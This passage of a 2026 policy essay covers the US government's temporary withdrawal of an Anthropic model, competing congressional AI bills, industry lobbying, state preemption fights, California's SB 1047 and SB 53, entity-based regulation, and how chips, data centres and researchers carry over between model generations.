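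Critics also suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional. When the export letter arrived, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the retaliation explanation, though that request was polite and allowed a limited launch, while Anthropic faced a shutdown. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models. It worries that a president who controls releases in secret could favour friendly companies or demand changes to a model's output on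 politics.

The most damaging practical objection is the Center for Data Innovation's warning that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if they expect to lose products when flaws are reported. Anthropic lost its product for almost three weeks after Amazon found a flaw and the government heard about it. A review before release depends on testers and developers telling officials what they find, so a government that punishes disclosure may end up with less information.

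*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of intermediate remedies. For example, the Commerce Department might have ordered Anthropic to block certain requests within a few days or to limit the model to known customers. Instead, it used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the model from Americans as well.

### The bills before Congress

Legislators tried to replace this improvised process with a statute. In July, a bipartisan group led by Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By mid-September,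 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three stronger proposals then under consideration. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

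| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
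| Status | Introduced on 3 December | New version of the July bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The MONITOR Act differs from the others mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. If a developer needs approval, its model stays off the market until officials decide, so an overworked regulator would hold up harmless models. If the government can only block a release, the developer can go ahead until it does, and an overworked regulator would let dangerous models through. Approval protects the public better when tests are slow or ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology tests were, but it also gives officials more room for the favouritism that critics feared in June. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, formalising the administration's current approach.

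Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models earlier in development, before a company used them internally. A check at public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

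But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the current pace, a developer would release four more generations in that time, and METR's time horizons would grow 32-fold. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For the first 18 months, the government would still act case by case, although with clearer authority than it had over Fable.

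None of the three bills is law. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

A statute could also restrict the government more than the current unclear rules do. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it even harder, legally, to block a dangerous model. Any clear procedure limits what officials can do outside it, which protects companies from arbitrary orders but could leave the public less protected if the procedure is too demanding.

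### Acting before release and after it

The two cases in June support the recurring-window argument that a government can change a model with less disruption before it has users. Stopping Fable after three days interrupted its customers' work around the world. Limiting GPT-5.6 before its general release made most customers wait about two weeks for a model they had not yet used. But OpenAI was negotiating after Anthropic's shutdown and may have feared the same, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of timing.

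The shutdown would also have done more harm if Fable had been Anthropic's only model. The letter did not cover the company's other models, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Rapid turnover helps a regulator because a recent predecessor is usually still available when a new model has to be withdrawn. The older model becomes a worse substitute as customers build work around abilities that only the new one has, but they had little time to do so in three days.

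The government still had its own reason to settle quickly. Rozenshtein noted within days that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Stopping a model for 19 days is therefore weak evidence that the government could keep one off the market for a year. It is no evidence that the government could stop models people have already downloaded, because Anthropic and OpenAI controlled access to theirs.

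No one can tell whether the intervention prevented an attack, either. If Kimi K2.7 and several other public models could already do what worried the government, shutting down Fable would have denied attackers very little. A safety benefit is more plausible for GPT-5.6, because testers got extra time before millions of people could use it. But OpenAI had planned to keep testing and strengthening its safeguards anyway.

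Even a regular 30-day review would do little to slow development. It would postpone each release by up to a month, but a developer could train the next model while officials tested the previous one, so the gap between releases would stay about the same. In June the government used its leverage to change a filter, a list of customers and a launch date, and to obtain promises about future testing. It did not change the companies' research budgets or training plans. Both companies released new models in September.

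## Firms that outlast their models

OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4 and Anthropic no longer offers Claude 2, but both companies still build some of the world's most capable models. The reply to the recurring-window argument would be much weaker if new companies led each generation, because governments would then mostly face developers with few customers, little money and no allies in the legislature.

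### The leading developers since 2020

The 2026 row of this table follows the ranking in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses scores from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Arena opened in 2023, so the other rows list, in no particular order, the companies behind the best-known general language models of those years. Choosing those companies involved some judgement.

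| Year | Leading developers | New to the group | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook | | |
| 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta (formerly Facebook) | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Meta |

Only OpenAI and Google appear in all three rows. Firms last much longer than models, but half of the leaders in 2026 didn't exist in 2020. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek in 2023.

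Few companies have left the field altogether. Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI's models for its main products, and Meta fell behind but kept developing its own. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The clearest example of a company that left is Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and so gained much of what Inflection had built.

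The order within the group changes more often. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023 with GPT-4 but ranked fourth in March 2026, although the gaps were small. On Arena's scale, people are expected to prefer the answer of a model that leads by d points with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). That probability is 53% for Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI and 61% for its 79-point lead over DeepSeek.

Market shares have shifted too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

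The study calls the result "moderately concentrated", which fits older US merger guidelines, where the cut-off for "highly concentrated" was 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered that cut-off to 1,800, so the market still counts as highly concentrated under them. The four largest companies hold 81% of the market, down from about 95%.

Concentration looks higher among business customers. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a survey of 495 American enterprises in which three providers received 88% of spending on access to models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports usage shares of 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, but warns that some such surveys count use and others count paid subscriptions. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, but customers who switch mostly move between the same few companies.

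### Whether new generations make old skills worthless

In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson offered an explanation of why some technical breakthroughs strengthen established companies and others ruin them. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a breakthrough can either build on what established companies already know how to do (competence-enhancing) or make that knowledge worthless (competence-destroying).

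Tushman and Anderson studied the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries. Jet aircraft were competence-enhancing for airlines, which still needed their experience of running routes and filling seats. The rotary kiln was competence-destroying for cement makers, whose skill was in running upright kilns. New firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying changes, which made an industry more turbulent, while existing firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing ones, which made it calmer.

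By this test, most recent generations of AI models have been competence-enhancing for the leading developers. GPT-4 used far more computing power than GPT-3, but engineers who had trained GPT-3 already knew much of what they needed to train GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 needed more skill in reinforcement learning, but the leading companies had been using that method for years to make chatbots follow instructions. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that practically every other frontier company copied the approach after OpenAI introduced o1. The agents of 2025 and 2026 extended the approach to longer tasks, and established developers led that change as well.

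A new generation of models can harm much of the software industry while strengthening the few companies that regulators of frontier AI care about. GPT-3, for example, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each, which devalued the skills of companies that built a specialised model for every language task.

DeepSeek is the hardest case to classify. In February 2025 its R1 model briefly matched the best American one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Tushman and Anderson would expect a newcomer to catch up like this after a competence-destroying change. But DeepSeek caught up by mastering the leaders' methods and using them more cheaply, and those methods kept their value. The leaders released better models within months.

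A refinement of the theory fits DeepSeek better. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer-drug research, argues that a breakthrough's effect on companies depends on how easily they can acquire the new skills, as well as on whether it destroys the old ones. In AI, companies can learn from published papers and hire one another's researchers, so a newcomer with enough money can catch up without a breakthrough of its own. xAI, for example, released Grok 3 less than two years after its founding.

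The leaders introduced most of these changes themselves, using skills they already had, which suggests that the changes were competence-enhancing. Inferring this just from the leaders' survival would be circular. Future changes might not build on the leaders' skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the possibility that automated AI research will find designs that need much less computing power, which would make the leaders' experience with enormous training runs less valuable. But the leaders also own the models most likely to automate the research, so they might be the first to benefit.

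Even a competence-destroying generation of models might not drive out the existing firms. The cancer-drug study starts from earlier findings that incumbents fall behind in research after such a change but can keep their market share if they have other assets, such as a sales force. A company in that position would still have money and contacts in government.

### Lobbying and elections

A company can use the income from one model to influence the rules for the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

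The older technology companies were already spending heavily on lobbying before the AI labs increased their own spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts Google's spending in the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million and Microsoft's at about $5 million, much the same as in previous years. OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million. Lobbyists told the Financial Times that the industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, although it had dropped out of the leading group of developers. Meta seems to have kept its capacity to lobby despite falling behind technically.

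Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. That is a huge sum in American politics but only about 0.01% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion. The industry could afford to spend many times as much if it thought the money would work.

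Much of the money went to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

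The political network Leading the Future began with about $100 million in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. It still had just over $20 million when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. Its donors had not needed to set up a new organisation, although OpenAI had replaced its leading model several times.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had introduced New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was over 40% of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

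Other legislators may take Bores's loss as a warning against writing AI laws. But it is weak evidence that the spending against him made voters reject his AI policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores's supporters had outspent the opposition.

The general election went worse for the industry. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network in close races also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

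The firms outlast their models, which gives them lasting influence, but they don't all use it to oppose regulation. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, an AI safety advocate, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's spending on Bores is an exception.

### The effort to override state laws

Leading the Future's demand for a national rulebook matters because the only American statutes on frontier models are state laws. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm a16z, gives a legal argument for limiting those laws. The US Constitution restricts states from excessively burdening interstate commerce, and the firm argues that proposals in California and New York risk doing so. It says states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national market for models to Congress.

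Congress has repeatedly failed to settle whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating language for a similar ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures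 is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to cancel a state law.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with AI systems used in important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can make a law more expensive to defend even if the company doesn't win, though the suits may not have been decisive in Colorado, since Polis had criticised the original law when he signed it.

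In Congress the trend went the other way. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their work, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By November, Trahan had rewritten it so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

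The campaign for a national override of state AI laws has outlasted several generations of models but has not produced a statute. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

### California's second attempt

California is a useful test of the firms' influence because it tried to regulate frontier developers twice within about a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were leading developers or major employers in the state both times.

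| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million | Those training models above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harms | Required, but the company writes its own framework and must follow it |
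| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to an existing state office |

SB 1047 defined critical harms as certain events that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer's failure to comply led to such harm, the attorney general could have sued for damages. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) also lists a public computing resource, CalCompute, among the bill's aims. SB 53 kept CalCompute but dropped most of the provisions that would have exposed companies to expensive lawsuits or given the state a say in their engineering.

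Most large technology companies were pleased with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. Newsom thought the bill too stringent and asked a group of experts for an alternative, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Leicht had predicted that the bill's opponents would return better organised. They were still around, but they didn't stop SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

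The most natural explanation is that SB 53 asked less of developers than SB 1047 had. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter and more flexible framework, which companies can fill in as they work out good practice. Several leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to keep publishing these and to follow them. The bills differed less in which models they covered. Newsom's veto message had complained that SB 1047 ignored small models that might be dangerous, but SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test that spared smaller companies from most duties.

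On this reading, the firms' persistence probably influenced what the law contained, though it didn't prevent one from passing. New models also made some difference, because developers' warnings about their next models, issued between the two bills, gave legislators a better reason to act than they had in 2024. One state's experience isn't enough to separate these causes, particularly since the same governor made both decisions.

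California's light first law, SB 53, did not prevent stricter ones either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois went further than California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. The companies that had helped defeat SB 1047 were still operating when Illinois adopted this requirement, less than two years after that bill was vetoed.

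### The case for regulating companies

The persistence of AI companies seems to be a problem for governments, but it also lets them oversee the same companies from one model to the next. An official who has examined how a company protects one model's weights already knows much of what matters for the next, because the company will use many of the same systems and staff. Ball adds that only a few firms build frontier models, so regulators can keep track of them without a large new bureaucracy.

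Ball and Ramakrishnan use this to argue for entity-based regulation. Their sample clause would cover a developer that spent $1 billion on research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The second condition would cover a new company before it has released anything. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computing power.

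The comparison with banks and drugs also concerns when a product can become dangerous. Once a manufacturer has shipped a batch of pills, its later actions usually can't make those pills more dangerous, so a regulator can approve each drug separately. A bank's failures can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank continuously. An AI model is more like the account, because a model that was safe on release can become dangerous if the company weakens its filters, fails to notice a new jailbreak or lets an insider tamper with it.

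Some dangers also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test by itself, but together they could be dangerous. In another of their examples, dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel, none large enough to cross a compute threshold. A regulator that supervises the company can ask about all of the company's models at once.

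Under this approach, regulators also wouldn't have to decide when a changed model counts as new, which gave the EU and California so much trouble. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. It would report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. The company would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because the law would cover it whether or not it found any.

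Entity-based regulation leaves open how strict the rules should be, so governments could have a stable target and still regulate it very weakly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples range from disclosure duties to the constant inspections and site licences used for nuclear power. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

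Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need revision less often than a compute threshold. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a company using a tenth of the threshold amount will reach the threshold in about a year and a half. A company that spends a tenth of the trigger amount on research and doubles its spending every year will take about 3.3 years (ln 10 / ln 2). The doubling is an assumption, but research budgets would have to grow as fast as training compute has for a spending trigger to need revision as soon.

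### How the state laws combine both tests

California's SB 53 uses the size of the company as well as the size of the model, so it is partly entity-based.

| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Basic transparency and incident reports | These duties plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
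| Has not | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the stricter duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These companies' frameworks must cover some of their general practices, such as how they secure their models and use them internally. But the companies only have to report on individual releases for models above the compute threshold. A small, capable model like o1-mini could therefore be released without a report, even though the law covers its developer.

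New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test instead of a revenue test, and it covered models made by distillation. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. That makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but New York lost a provision aimed at the small models that compute thresholds miss.

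Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed designs a sensible intermediate step. In the version closest to their own proposal, a company that trained a single model above the threshold would have all its risky activities supervised, including its work on smaller models.

### Newcomers, foreign developers and capture

A revenue test can miss a company that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, California would require only the basic reports. A $1 billion spending trigger would cover such a company as soon as it planned to spend that much in a year.

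A low-cost competitor is harder to catch with either test. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so DeepSeek's total spending was much higher. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it came close to $1 billion a year.

The problem grows as capabilities spread. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of any given capability falls about tenfold within roughly 12 months. If so, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop would cost about $10 million two years later, far too little to set off a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models developed behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the leading firms would still need supervision because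 new dangers are likely to appear there first.

Rules about developers are harder to enforce when the developer is foreign. Alibaba is large enough that a spending trigger would probably cover it, but American officials can't inspect the security or check the accounts at its offices in Hangzhou. A rule about the model may work better, because a government can forbid companies on its own territory to offer a particular model even if it has no power over the developer.

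Companies might also try to escape a spending trigger by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would be fairly obvious.

However, the small number of firms makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, perhaps because officials depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. An official who supervises the same few companies for years will learn a lot about them but hear mostly their point of view. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks is only partly reassuring, because American regulators were already supervising many of the banks that needed rescuing in 2008.

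Capture can also mean rules that large companies welcome because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Leicht notes that opponents made this accusation when safety advocates and leading developers supported the same testing requirements. a16z also objects that state bills burden start-ups with no ties to the state. Applying the rules only above a high spending or revenue threshold largely answers this objection, since start-ups would be exempt and the biggest companies would bear the costs.

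But those companies then have a strong interest in where the threshold is set. Raising it from $1 billion to $5 billion would look like a technical adjustment, though everyone involved would know which firms it exempted. Such a change would be easier to get through Congress if the leading developers agreed on it than it is now, while OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing campaigns.

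## Computing power, staff and know-how that carry over

Anthropic retires old models partly to free computing capacity for new ones. The successor runs on the same chips in the same buildings, and many of the same people train it. How much this limits a government depends on how long the chips, buildings and staff stay in place and which of them a rule has to change.

### How long chips and data centres last

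OpenAI and Anthropic now often retire a model after 12 to 16 months. Estimates of how long chips last vary widely. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking equipment have useful lives of five to six years. Fortune (2026) reports Jassy's figure but compares buying AI chips to restocking a supermarket. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a range of one to three years, partly because an unnamed Google architect thought that heat and electrical stress would wear out a busy chip within three. One unnamed architect's opinion is weak evidence, but Amazon has an interest in a longer estimate, because spreading the cost of chips over more years raises the profits it reports now.

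Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as its older H100, so a company at the frontier may want to replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes how the old chips might move from training new models to running existing ones, and later to general scientific computing. A chip could therefore earn money for five or six years, even if it is competitive at the frontier for only a year or two.

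Data centre buildings can last much longer than the servers inside them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres 7 to 40 years (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

| | Lifetime | Four-month model generations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Model in service | 12 to 16 months | 3 to 4 |
| Chip at the frontier | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 |
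| Chip in any use | 1 to 6 years | 3 to 18 |
| Data centre | 7 to 40 years | 21 to 120 |

### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald, who compiles these figures, puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Not all of this is for AI, since about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, about double the average for 2009 to 2024.

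Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips in Epoch's January 2026 count needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The total has probably more than doubled since then. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, even as the total multiplied.

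OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million by the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

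Because developers rent data centres, a data centre can stay in use after its tenants and their models have been replaced. Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 and was overtaken within a year. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1.

Companies have also committed to computing power that doesn't exist yet. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Meta will begin leasing data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. At the current pace, developers will have released several more generations of models by then.

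AI data centres are the kind of project that Collingridge considered especially hard to correct, because they are large, expensive and slow to build. In mid-2026 the largest known one, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each had capital spending that exceeded the cash from their operations. If a government ordered these companies to leave chips idle, it would make it harder for them to earn the money back.

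### How quickly a rule on new chips takes hold

A government can still set conditions on the chips that companies buy next. Suppose the world's computing power grows g-fold a year, nobody retires any chips, and a rule applies to every chip sold after a certain date. After t years, total computing power will have grown by a factor of g^t, so the old chips' share of it will have fallen to g^(−t).

Epoch AI earlier estimated g at 3.3, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. The latest estimate is lower. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

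| Growth after the rule takes effect | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Sales stay constant | 52% | 35% | 27% |

The last row assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and stopped growing on the day the rule took effect. The rule would still cover nearly half the stock within a year, because the existing stock equals only about 13 months of sales at the latest rate (1/ln 2.5 years).

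Both of Epoch's estimates are for sales, and the total stock of chips can grow at a different rate for a while. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because there were so few chips before the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

The disputed lifespan of chips has a limited effect on old chips' share of the stock, which falls mainly because the stock grows. If companies retired every chip after exactly three years, old chips would make up 10% of the stock after two years instead of 16%. With a six-year life, the figure would still be 16%. Old chips' share of the capacity to run models falls even faster. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much more than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Chips from before that year would then supply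 only 22% of the capacity for agents.

Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to prove their location before they will work, using a mechanism that owners can't switch off or tamper with. A trusted server could send the chip a message that only that chip can sign, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem nearer.

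The same growth makes export limits more effective. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. If a country with 10% of the stock could obtain no more, its share would fall to 4% after a year and 1.6% after two. In practice, its share would fall more slowly because the country could smuggle chips in, make its own or rent computing power abroad.

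However, a small share can be a lot of computing power. One per cent of the stock in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. If governments waited another year to impose a rule, about two and a half times as many chips would fall outside it.

Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, 150,000 old chips could do after two years what would have taken 1.35 million at the start. Over time, they would matter less in the race to build the best model but more to someone trying to build one with a particular dangerous ability.

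A rule on new chips also would not change who owns them, as most would go to the same five companies. A location check could show that a chip was in Indiana rather than Shanghai, but officials would need another method to find out what its owner was training on it.

### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers take their expertise with them when they change jobs, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did a founder of Safe Superintelligence. Expertise has also moved from start-ups back to the biggest companies. In 2024 Google rehired the founders of the chatbot start-up Character.AI, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. Meta recruited heavily from its rivals in 2025 but still wasn't among the leading developers in March 2026, so hiring experienced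 researchers may not be enough to catch up quickly.

These moves seem to have increased the number of companies that can build frontier models without spreading the skill far beyond one group of people. But these are only the best-known cases, and most researchers may move differently.

Staff moving between two American companies makes little difference to a regulator that supervises both. If they start a new company, it is harder to regulate because its revenue may be too low for the rules to apply. Staff who move abroad can take their expertise outside the regulator's jurisdiction entirely.

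Barnett considers how a government could restrict research itself. It could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but this wouldn't work if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. It would also be far more intrusive than anything in California's SB 53. Barnett sees one advantage today, which is that fairly few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. A government would therefore find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. If AI systems could do the research, the project wouldn't need to recruit them.

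### How one model helps to build the next

A company's research budget produces knowledge as well as finished models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its R&D computing power for research and experiments rather than final training runs. The company learned from those experiments which designs work, and it keeps that knowledge when it retires a model.

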